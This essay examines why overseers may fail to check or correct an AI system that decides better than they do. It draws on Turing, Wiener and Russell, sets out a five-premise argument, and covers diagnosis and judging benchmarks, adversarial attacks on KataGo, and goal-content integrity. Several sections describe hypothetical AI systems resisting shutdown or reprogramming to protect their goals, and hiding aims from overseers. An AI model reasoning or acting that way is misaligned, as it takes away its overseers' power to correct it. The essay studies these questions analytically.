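# Overseeing an AI System That Makes Better Decisions Than Its Overseers

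## The argument and its premises

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, an AI system makes decisions, and people watch those decisions and correct the bad ones. This works well when the people understand the task better than the system does. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and computer scientists have worried about what happens when the system understands it better. If an AI system pursues a stable goal and reliably makes better decisions than the people overseeing it, those people may be unable to check its decisions or stop it. This could happen even if the system is not conscious and bears no one ill will.

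Chess offers a small version of the problem. Suppose a team asks a novice to approve or veto each of a grandmaster's moves. The grandmaster proposes to give up the queen for a pawn, which looks like a blunder to the novice but may begin a forced win twelve moves long. If the novice vetoes every move that looks odd, the team loses the benefit of having a grandmaster, but if the novice approves everything, the review has no effect. The problem is worse if someone has bribed the grandmaster to lose, because the grandmaster knows what a novice would notice and can choose losing moves that don't look like blunders.

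The novice is the *overseer*, the person or group responsible for checking a system's decisions and correcting them. *Checking* means telling whether a proposed or completed decision is good or harmful, which the novice cannot do. *Countering* means stopping or reversing a decision despite resistance from whoever made it. The novice does not need to counter anything as long as the grandmaster respects the veto. This respect is *deference*. In an AI system, deference is the willingness to let its overseer veto its action or switch it off. If the grandmaster did not defer and the two settled their disagreement by playing chess, the novice would lose.

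In this argument, the quality of a decision is its *expected utility*, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the queen sacrifice wins seven times in ten, draws once and loses twice. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.75. A cautious retreat that wins twice in ten, draws seven times and loses once has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × ½ + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55. The sacrifice is the better decision even though it loses twice as often. The novice therefore could not conclude from a lost game that the grandmaster had chosen badly, so checking a decision after its outcome is known can be nearly as hard as checking it beforehand.

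### Turing, Wiener and Russell

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the question in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. It was the third of five talks by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, traces a disagreement in the series about a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. People usually took the remark to mean that a machine can do only what its programmers know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree, the first speaker, accepted this claim. Max Newman, the second, had reservations, and Turing rejected it.

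Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but he said they need not know what will follow from their orders, any more than someone planting a seed needs to understand germination. In a BBC discussion recorded the next January, he added that one could in principle predict a computer's surprises, though it was usually too much trouble, and that anyone who did predict everything a computer would do might as well do without it. This bears directly on oversight, because the machine is useful for the same reason that its output is difficult to foresee.

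The 1951 talk also contains the best-known early remark about the off switch. Turing observed that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Perhaps people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, but even then the species would "feel greatly humbled". He placed this among the irrational arguments against thinking machines, the ones that come from disliking the idea, and he did not argue that the switch would fail. But by saying "strategic moments" he assumed, perhaps without meaning to, that someone would know when to turn off the power.

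Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from that prediction in *If We Succeed* (2022). Russell reads it as a response to a plain difficulty: intelligence gives humans power over other species, so people who build something more intelligent than themselves must find a way to keep power over it indefinitely.

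Turing does not explain in either talk how overseers would lose control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, tried to explain it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but argued that they may do so only long after it has finished its task. Criticism is useless by then, just as deciding to brake is useless once the car has hit the wall. This argument applies even if the machine is no cleverer than its operator, because speed alone can make its decisions impossible to correct.

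Wiener's main example was a program that learned to play checkers. Between games it reviewed its past play and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as pieces won and mobility, looking for the weights that best matched wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". The example supports a narrower conclusion, that the programmer no longer understood why the program played as it did and could not foresee its moves or outplay it. The programmer could still turn it off, and the program had no means of preventing that.

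An overseer may lack the power to stop a machine, or may have a working switch but lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener drew this distinction, which the checkers case blurs, from neurology. A patient with paralysis cannot move, whereas a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Wiener's example of an overseer without the necessary information is the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, who goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

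In the bottle factory example, the machine has the wrong goal and its owner intervenes too late, and Wiener thought this combination was the dangerous one. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His grimmest example was a learning machine trained on war games to decide when to launch weapons. If the game's scoring rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

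Wiener also doubted that a servant could be both brilliant and docile. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, giving the example of a clever Greek slave with a duller Roman master, where the slave must often have been the one who ran the household. This argument applies less well to machines than his others do, because a slave already has wishes of his own, and we would need a further reason to expect the same of a machine whose goal came from its builders.

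Russell gave such a reason in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, which the website Edge published in November 2014. In that piece, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of machines taking over a kind of religion. He asked readers to imagine cheap assassination drones, released either by disaffected teenagers or by an algorithm. The harm would be the same, he argued, so society should worry about the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world, rather than the algorithm. Russell wrote that the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make ...", where quality means the expected utility of the actions taken. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, quotes a further clause in which Russell presumes that the human designer specifies the utility function, the rule that scores outcomes.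 Lanier's comparison leaves out Russell's concern because it assumes that the decisions are equally good in both cases, and how hard a swarm of drones is to stop depends a great deal on how good the decisions directing it are.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* sets out the two problems that Russell thought high-quality decisions could create. First, the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has. Russell gave the first problem a mathematical form. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values because the objective doesn't constrain them. For example, a delivery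 scheduler that scores routes by time and fuel will schedule exhausted drivers if that saves four minutes, because its objective has no term for their sleep.

In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell rejects the reply that people can always switch the machine off, because a superintelligent system will have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. The system doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, only an objective that it will fail to achieve if someone switches it off. Russell compares the hope of simply using the switch to the hope of beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, simply by putting stones on the right squares, which is a correct instruction that the player cannot carry out.

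### Five premises

None of these writers set the argument out step by step. Put together, their points give it five premises.

1. The system makes better decisions than its overseers.
2. It has a stable goal that differs from theirs.
3. They cannot check its decisions.
4. They cannot counter its decisions.
5. It has no reason to defer to them.

A system has a *stable goal* if its choices consistently serve the same goal across situations and over time. Premises 3 and 4 correspond to Wiener's ataxia and paralysis, respectively. The usual support for premise 3 is Vinge's principle, a rule of thumb that nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do. Premise 4 is close to what Russell means by power, the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

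The five do not all do the same work, and the conclusion does not need all of them at once. To correct a harmful decision, overseers must recognise it as harmful. Then they must either force a stop or rely on the system to give way. Correction therefore takes the failure of premise 3 together with the failure of at least one of premises 4 and 5. Turned round, this says when oversight breaks down:

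**Oversight fails if 3 holds, or if 4 and 5 both hold.**

| Can the overseers check the decision? | Can they counter it? | Does the system defer? | What becomes of a harmful decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | It goes ahead unrecognised |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | The overseers stop it |
| Yes | No | Yes | They object and the system gives way |
| Yes | No | No | It goes ahead over their objection |

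Premise 3 is thus enough by itself to defeat the case for oversight, while premises 4 and 5 defeat it only together. If the system never resists, overseers do not need to be able to force it to comply, and if they can reliably force it, its reluctance does not matter. Anyone defending oversight therefore has to show that overseers can check the system's decisions and that they can either compel the system to comply or rely on it to do so.

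Overseers who cannot check any of a system's decisions can still refuse them all. A blanket veto stops the harmful decisions along with the good ones, provided that the system defers or the overseers can enforce the veto. But then they can't use the system, and most people who build one want to use it. The premises can also hold for some decisions and fail for others. An accountant, for example, may be able to check a system's payroll but not its trading strategy.

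Premises 1 and 2 are not part of the rule for failure. They are included to make the other premises believable and to show why failure matters. Premise 1 says there is a *capability gap*, a difference in ability between system and overseer on the task. It is the main reason offered for premises 3 and 4, since with a large enough gap the overseer would be unable to see the system's reasons or block its countermoves. Premise 1 supports these premises but does not prove them, because some decisions might be easy to check despite the gap. Overseers can also react too late to a machine whose only advantage is speed, as in Wiener's factory.

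Premise 2 supports the argument in two ways. Because the system's goal *differs* from the overseers', some of its best decisions will be bad by their standards, so oversight has something to catch. Because the goal is *stable*, the system has reason to treat correction as a loss, which is the argument for premise 5. A system whose goals changed every hour would have little reason to protect what it will do tomorrow.

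Premise 1 alone therefore does not prove that the system will cause harm. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon's technique usually benefits from the surgeon's superior skill, and the novice's team benefits from the grandmaster's skill if nobody has bribed the grandmaster. Superior skill does not prove safety either. Russell points out that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The car will get more reliably to wherever someone has told it to go. Russell writes elsewhere that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions when human and machine objectives diverge.

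### Escape or obedience

The phrase "optimal-decision argument" could refer to either of two different claims about such a system. The first is a reason to think that the system will escape control. The system takes whatever action best serves its goal, and correction would interfere with that goal, so its best decision is to avoid correction. The second is that designers could keep control by arranging matters so that accepting correction is the system's best decision. The system would then use its skill to obey its overseers instead of evading them.

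Both claims assume a system that reliably picks the action with the highest expected utility, but they differ over which action that is. Suppose Wiener's bottle factory has an AI controller that values only bottles, and the manager reaches for the off switch. If the controller gives way, it makes no more bottles. If it resists and has a nine in ten chance of staying on to make another 100,000, the expected value of resisting is 90,000 bottles. Resisting would still be the better choice at a one in ten chance, unless it also meant losing bottles. A controller that worked for the owner's profit, and did not know whether the bottles were selling, could treat the manager's attempt to switch it off as useful information. This is roughly the idea behind the assistance games and the off-switch game that Russell and colleagues have proposed.

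The prediction of escape and the proposal for control therefore rest on the same calculation with different quantities in it, so it is reasonable to ask whether designers can keep a system under control by making obedience its own best decision. If they can, premise 5 is false, and premise 4 no longer matters, because overseers do not need to overpower a system that obeys. Obedience alone does not refute premise 3, however. Suppose the designers secure only obedience, so that the controller still counts only bottles but stops as soon as the manager asks. The owner still goes bankrupt, because for six months nobody knows to ask it to stop.

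## What it means to make better decisions

Premise 1, that the system makes better decisions than its overseers, is incomplete. One decision maker can be better than another only for a particular goal and range of situations. A grandmaster makes better decisions than a novice when the goal is to win at chess, but may be no better at choosing a hotel for their team.

*Decision quality* is how well a decision maker's choices can be expected to achieve a stated goal, measured by expected utility. The queen sacrifice, with its expected utility of 0.75, was a single choice. To rate a decision maker *D* over a whole domain, one averages across the situations that may arise there:

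*Q*(*D*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *EU*(*D*(*s*))

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*, *D*(*s*) is the action that *D* takes in it, and *EU* is that action's expected utility. One decision maker is better than another if its *Q* is higher for the same goal and situations. *EU* has to be calculated from the best probabilities that anyone could estimate from the available information. If it were calculated from the decision maker's own probabilities, a gambler who felt sure of winning would score well on every bet.

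Speed raises *Q* only where delay makes the outcome worse. Replying in a millisecond doesn't help a chess program in a game played by post. Knowledge raises *Q* only if the decision maker uses it. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, makes this point in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). He says AI has become very good at getting full marks on multiple-choice medical questions, but no patient ever came to him "with a nice summary". A doctor must decide what to ask before most of that knowledge is useful.

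An AI system can make better decisions than people in one domain without general intelligence, the ability to learn and act well in many domains. A chess program, for example, can outplay everyone alive without it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, also distinguishes superhuman performance from optimal performance. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe is not superhuman, because a careful child can manage it, and a superhuman chess program can still lose to a stronger program. Arbital also describes an intermediate standard, *efficiency*, under which an agent may make mistakes but never one that people could have predicted.

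### The best choice with limited computation

Outside small games, no real system is optimal. To be sure of choosing the action with the highest expected utility, it would have to compare every action and follow up every consequence, and even chess has too many lines of play for that. In the 1990s Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality*, a standard that a real machine could meet and that applies to programs instead of actions. For a particular computer, range of situations and utility function, the bounded-optimal program is the one whose behaviour has the highest expected utility of all the programs the computer can run. This expected utility takes into account that the world keeps changing while the program computes.

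How good a decision is can depend on how long it takes to make. Suppose an ambulance service has two routing programs. The first takes five minutes to compare every route and finds a ten-minute drive. The second finds a twelve-minute drive within a second. The ambulance arrives after fifteen minutes with the first program and after about twelve with the second, so the second program makes the better decision even though it picks a slower route.

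A program can therefore be the best that its hardware allows and still make mistakes. Many of these mistakes will occur in rare situations, because handling those well adds little to average performance. In practice, designers find a good program rather than the bounded-optimal one. But the overseers also have limited time and attention, so Premise 1 is a comparison between two imperfect decision makers, and one can still be much better than the other. For example, a chess grandmaster who finds the best move seven times in ten is far better than a novice who finds it once in ten.

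### Simulated diagnosis

Medicine offers one of the clearest recent comparisons of human and AI decisions. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, an announcement about its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, alongside a paper in *Science*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind it, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order medical tests, or commit to a final diagnosis.

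A language model, a program that produces text, acts as gatekeeper. It has the full case file but reveals a finding only when a player asks for it. If a player orders a test that the published case never mentions, the gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case, because in early trials the answer "not available" had hinted that the player was pursuing the wrong line of inquiry. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the true diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Since a language model might have memorised published cases, Nori and colleagues did not use the 56 most recent ones during development.

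MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The two figures for physicians matter because of an objection to the 2025 version of the study, in which 21 generalists averaged 20%. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) complained that the researchers had restricted the doctors' access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, and that 21 doctors were too few for broad conclusions. The 2026 results answer the complaint about textbooks, because references added 14 points to the physicians' score, out of a gap of 61. The complaint about colleagues still stands, because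 the physicians worked alone and a generalist with a baffling case would normally call a specialist.

MAI-DxO, by contrast, simulates colleagues by making one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. But the panel doesn't explain most of the lead. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's model o3 scored 78.6% by itself and 79.9% inside the panel. The panel mainly cut the cost of tests and visits, from $7,850 to $2,397 a case.

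On these cases, premise 1 is true of individual generalists, but it is less clear whether it is true of a hospital. EconoTimes points out that the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes, and Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks* already provides some evidence from outside simulations, as it describes a comparison that included real emergency room data.

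### Better by whose goal

Nori and colleagues recorded costs as well as accuracy, so their figures can show how a ranking of decision makers depends on the goal. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth a fixed sum and a wrong one is worth nothing. A decision maker's average value per case is then its accuracy times that sum, minus its average cost per case.

| Decision maker (2025 results) | Correct | Cost per case | Net value if a correct diagnosis is worth $10,000 | Net value if it is worth $100,000 |
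|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 | −$963 | $17,037 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $2,185 | $46,555 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10 | $70,750 |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 | $5,593 | $77,503 |
| MAI-DxO set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 | $1,366 | $78,316 |

If a correct diagnosis is worth $10,000, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, is a better decision maker than o3, although o3 is right far more often. At $100,000, o3 is better. MAI-DxO's accurate setting is better than its ordinary one only when a correct diagnosis is worth more than about $85,000. The ordinary setting beats the physicians however much a correct diagnosis is worth, because it is both cheaper and more accurate. This is a strong kind of superiority, but it covers only cost and accuracy. A diagnosis that names the right general kind of disease but badly mistakes its cause counts as wrong, just like one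 that would probably lead to harmful care.

Russell's distinction between being better at making decisions and making better decisions generalizes this point. Let *U*ₘ be the machine's utility function and *U*ₕ the overseers'. The machine is better at making decisions if it achieves more of *U*ₘ than the overseers could. By the overseers' standards, it makes better decisions only if its choices score higher on *U*ₕ. If o3's utility function includes only accuracy and the patient also cares about the bill, an improved o3 that orders every test with the slightest chance of helping is more skilled but worse for the patient.

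The argument about control needs premise 1 only in the sense of *U*ₘ, and premise 2 supplies the difference between *U*ₘ and *U*ₕ.

People may also disagree about what *U*ₕ is. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and, in a later study, to 91 students. The defendant had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether he could be guilty only if he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. An earlier decision supported the conviction in half the versions and reversal in the rest. The versions also differed in whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, which was supposed to make no legal difference.

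GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It mostly followed precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect. The opposite was true of the judges. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Three judges also gave reasons that supported the opposite verdict from the one they entered, which GPT-4o never did. However, the conditions were unequal, since the judges had an hour with the full documents, while GPT-4o had no time limit and read summaries of the longest ones because the originals were too long for it to process.

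Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge. They argue that its decisions resembled the students', and hardly anyone thinks students judge better than professionals. But this argument assumes much of what is in dispute. People who believe judges should follow precedent can say that the students did this particular task better, despite their inexperience. Those who want judges to soften a rule when it leads to a bad result will prefer the professionals, who broke no rule by departing from the precedent, because it was persuasive and not binding. Posner and Saran concede that no objective standard can settle the matter. The experiment is also weak evidence about judges in general, because it had only about eight judges for each version.

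Other models were also strict. In 12 of 14 reruns, most of them on newer models, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', though sympathy did affect some models' decisions. GPT-4o stayed strict even when Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who weighs policy and morality as well as the rules. It upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons for doing so.

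Bail is a clearer case because the law specifies the goal. New York requires judges to set bail by flight risk alone. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose statistical model predicted that risk much better than judges did from the same information. Using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no rise in crime. But some of the judges' apparent errors came from weighing public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which the statute did not allow. They were partly pursuing a different goal, so the model's advantage shows only that they were worse at achieving the statutory one.

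### Strong on average, weak in places

An average can also hide rare disasters. A trading system might gain $1 on 999 trades out of 1,000 and lose $500 on the other. It would average about 50 cents a trade, more than a system that always gains 40 cents. An owner who could not survive a $500 loss should still choose the second system.

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, is the standard example of a system that plays well on average but has a serious weakness. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker was poor at Go in general. It won by luring KataGo into blunders, most famously by letting it build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until too late. Human experts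 learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without computer help.

The weakness has been hard to fix. It persisted after KataGo's developers trained the program on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the first, tried training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past all of them.

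In Arbital's terms, KataGo is superhuman but not efficient, because people can predict one of its mistakes. This is roughly what one would expect of a program tuned for average results, since the ring almost never comes up in ordinary games. The mistake weakens the word "reliably" in the argument about control, because a system may make better decisions than its overseers all year and still lose to someone who searches for its blind spot. But the overseers benefit only if they find the blind spot first, and Wang and colleagues found KataGo's by playing a huge number of practice games against a program that could not change in response.

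AI's record is also weaker on open-ended work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on this work and its performance on tasks whose results can be verified. A game of Go has a winner and each of the hospital cases had a known diagnosis, but the war crimes appeal had no answer to score against. When people can't agree on a score, it is harder to train a system to outperform them and to show that it does. Most of the evidence for premise 1 therefore comes from tasks where an overseer has some way to check the result, at least eventually.

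### How general the superiority must be

A system that outperforms its overseer in only one domain may still be difficult to check in that domain. For example, a generalist doctor who would have solved a third of the hard cases is poorly placed to overrule a system that solves five in six, even if the system can do nothing but diagnose.

A system needs more than better decisions to resist correction. KataGo can beat anyone at Go, but anyone can unplug it, because all it can do is choose Go moves. Arbital names two abilities that a system would need before people had to worry about it resisting shutdown. One is *big-picture strategic awareness*, which means knowing that it runs on a computer, that people can shut the computer down, and that its goal would then probably go unmet. The other is planning across domains, working back from a goal through steps that draw on different kinds of knowledge.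 Arbital compares narrow systems to bees and beavers. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The diagnosis test measures neither ability, because the system can only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis.

How many more domains the system must master is disputed. Overseers can choose the domain in which they oppose it, for instance by cutting the power, freezing a bank account or calling the police, which suggests that a system would need broad superiority to be safe from them. Arbital replies that a large enough lead in one domain, such as persuasion, could make up for weakness in the rest, much as a superhuman Go player might beat the best human despite giving a two-stone handicap. But overseers, unlike Go players, can change the rules, for instance by refusing to talk to the system.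 The reply works only if the overseers can't keep the system out of the domain where it leads.

A reader commenting on the Arbital entry raises a different objection, that many of the hard problems arise at intermediate levels, with systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The results from medicine, law and Go fit that description better than they fit a single scale with machines above people. So premise 1 has to be tested separately for each use of a system, by asking both whether the system beats its overseers at the task and whether it beats them at anticipating and blocking their attempts to stop it. A hospital may be unable to judge the advice of a system that is better only at diagnosis, but it can still turn the system off.

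## What a stable goal adds to the argument

Premise 2 is that the system has a stable goal, which its choices consistently serve, and that this goal differs from its overseers'. People often use "goal" for three other things. A *training objective* is the score that developers use to adjust a program while they build it. The finished program may serve some other end that also scored well. For example, a controller trained to fill a warehouse with bottles may have learned only to run the conveyor belt at full speed. An *instruction* is a request that the system receives while it runs, and it may follow the request for an hour and then lose track of it. A *habit* is a fixed response to a familiar situation. One can tell a habit from a goal by breaking the link between an action and its usual result. If the belt starts dropping bottles on the floor, a controller whose goal is a full warehouse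 will stop the belt, while one that only has a habit of running the belt will keep it going. The difference matters for oversight because a system with only a habit won't look for a way around someone who blocks it.

### A goal that leaves something out

A goal that differs only slightly from the overseers' can still cause great harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's point about variables missing from an objective. Their example is a content recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value the site at the sum of its scores on all four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squared scores at 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers tell the system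 to maximise those two.

Suppose the site starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement, and that no score can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

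The designers do well at first, and midway their total reaches the maximum the cap allows. The system keeps going because its own score is still rising. In the last step, it takes 2 points from diversity and well-being to raise its own score by 0.14. Anyone who tested it only in the first half would have concluded that its goal was fine.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, everything missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. As long as diversity is above its minimum, the system can cut it a little and use the freed attention to increase revenue. They also prove when the designers' total will end up below any given level. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted variable must be able to fall far enough. If a rule prevented the second condition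 from being met by keeping diversity and well-being from dropping below 4, the site would end at about 19.7, which is better than where it began.

A goal can also go wrong by counting something extra, such as a stepping stone to the real goal. Suppose reaching the real goal earns an agent 100 points but then takes it out of action for 1,000 steps, so that an agent pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 points a step. If the agent also earns 5 points for every step it spends on the stepping stone, it earns about fifty times more by never leaving it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in a case like this, even a slight confusion of means and ends produces severe misalignment.

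Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose to remedy omissions by letting people revise the objective at regular intervals, each time listing the things they currently care about most. The website's designers would step in midway, when all four scores were 5. Their total is then guaranteed to improve as long as the system doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than they can react, or hinder them from changing its objective. A system with a stable goal may have a reason to hinder them from changing it.

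### Why a system would protect its goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, which represent their goals, from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it *goal-content integrity*, and reasoned in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. If the owner of the bottle factory plans to reprogram the controller to make jars, this reasoning has five steps.

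1. The controller's goal concerns the future: it counts the bottles made by the end of the year.
2. The controller predicts that its own later actions will affect that number.
3. It predicts that it will make 100,000 more bottles if nobody reprograms it, and 10,000 if the owner does.
4. It scores both futures by the goal it has now. Jars count for nothing, so reprogramming costs 90,000 bottles.
5. It prevents the reprogramming if it expects to lose fewer bottles by doing so than it saves.

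Each step contains an assumption that may be false. A controller whose goal covers only today's shift has no reason to protect that goal after the shift ends. If another machine would make the bottles just as well, the controller's later actions don't matter to its goal. It may not know that it is a program that people can edit, which is part of what Arbital calls big-picture strategic awareness. It may have no way to prevent the change, or only ones that would take a lot of resources. If it treated its goal as a guess about what the owner wants, it could count the owner's wish to reprogram it as evidence that the guess was wrong.

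Bostrom points out that the argument covers only final goals, since any intelligent agent will drop a subgoal that has stopped being useful. He also lists cases in which an agent has reason to change even a final goal. It may need to win the trust of others who can inspect its goals, or others may have preferences about what its goals are. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or storing part of the goal may use more resources than that part is ever likely to justify. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the case of trust, suggesting that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. An overseer who can inspect a system's goal and has something worth offering in return might therefore get the system to accept a change.

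Goal-content integrity is one instance of *instrumental convergence*, the broader claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals also includes survival, better technology and more resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. He writes that becoming a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try because he values the time it would take more than the money. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he also gives a counterexample to goal protection, in which an agent's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it gives the agent the goal of pushing the right one instead, so the agent can't serve its goal without changing it.

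Gallow then assumes that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires and works out which choices they would, on average, make rational. He finds biases towards keeping one's present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks it may predict little unless one knows the agent's goals or the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences is strong enough to show that AI poses an existential risk.

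These critics are mainly attacking the prediction that AI will disempower humanity. The argument about oversight needs only the weaker claim that a system may resist correction, which it could do without seeking power over anyone. Goal protection is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms, but the bias he finds toward it can be slight. It means only that the agent is more likely to keep its desires than if it chose at random, and a developer who trains a system doesn't pick its desires at random anyway. Training might make the system willing to accept changes, or it might give the system a goal that changes would seriously hinder.

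### How stability also helps overseers

A stable goal also makes a system's behavior easier to predict. Bostrom notes that if designers succeed in giving an agent a goal that it stably pursues, they can predict before building it that it will pursue that goal, and greater intelligence will only make it more resourceful in doing so. Stability also makes tests more informative. A month of trials is good evidence of what a purchasing system will do next year if it always buys the cheapest safe part, but much weaker evidence if its priorities shift with the wording of the last email it read.

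A system whose priorities shift would struggle to deceive its overseers for a year, because it would have to keep the same hidden aim throughout. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, observe that agents' inability to hold a goal over long tasks currently limits the risk of deception, and that agents that are better at holding one may also be less corrigible. A developer who makes a system more reliable therefore removes a protection against deception as well as a source of error. This is a good trade if the goal is right, or if people can still correct it.

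### Must a capable system have a stable goal?

Some writers have argued that any sufficiently capable system will behave as though it had a goal of this kind. They usually start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
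- *Transitivity*: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse a preference between them.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The theorem leaves open whether capable agents satisfy the axioms. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that they will, because an agent that violates the axioms will lose things it values. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each improvement. A trader can keep selling it the drink it prefers to its current one until its money runs out. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales sets out how such cases lead to forecasts about AI: advanced AI will avoid exploitation,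 avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what a maximiser will do. Bales concludes in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the argument fails, though he thinks its failure is instructive.

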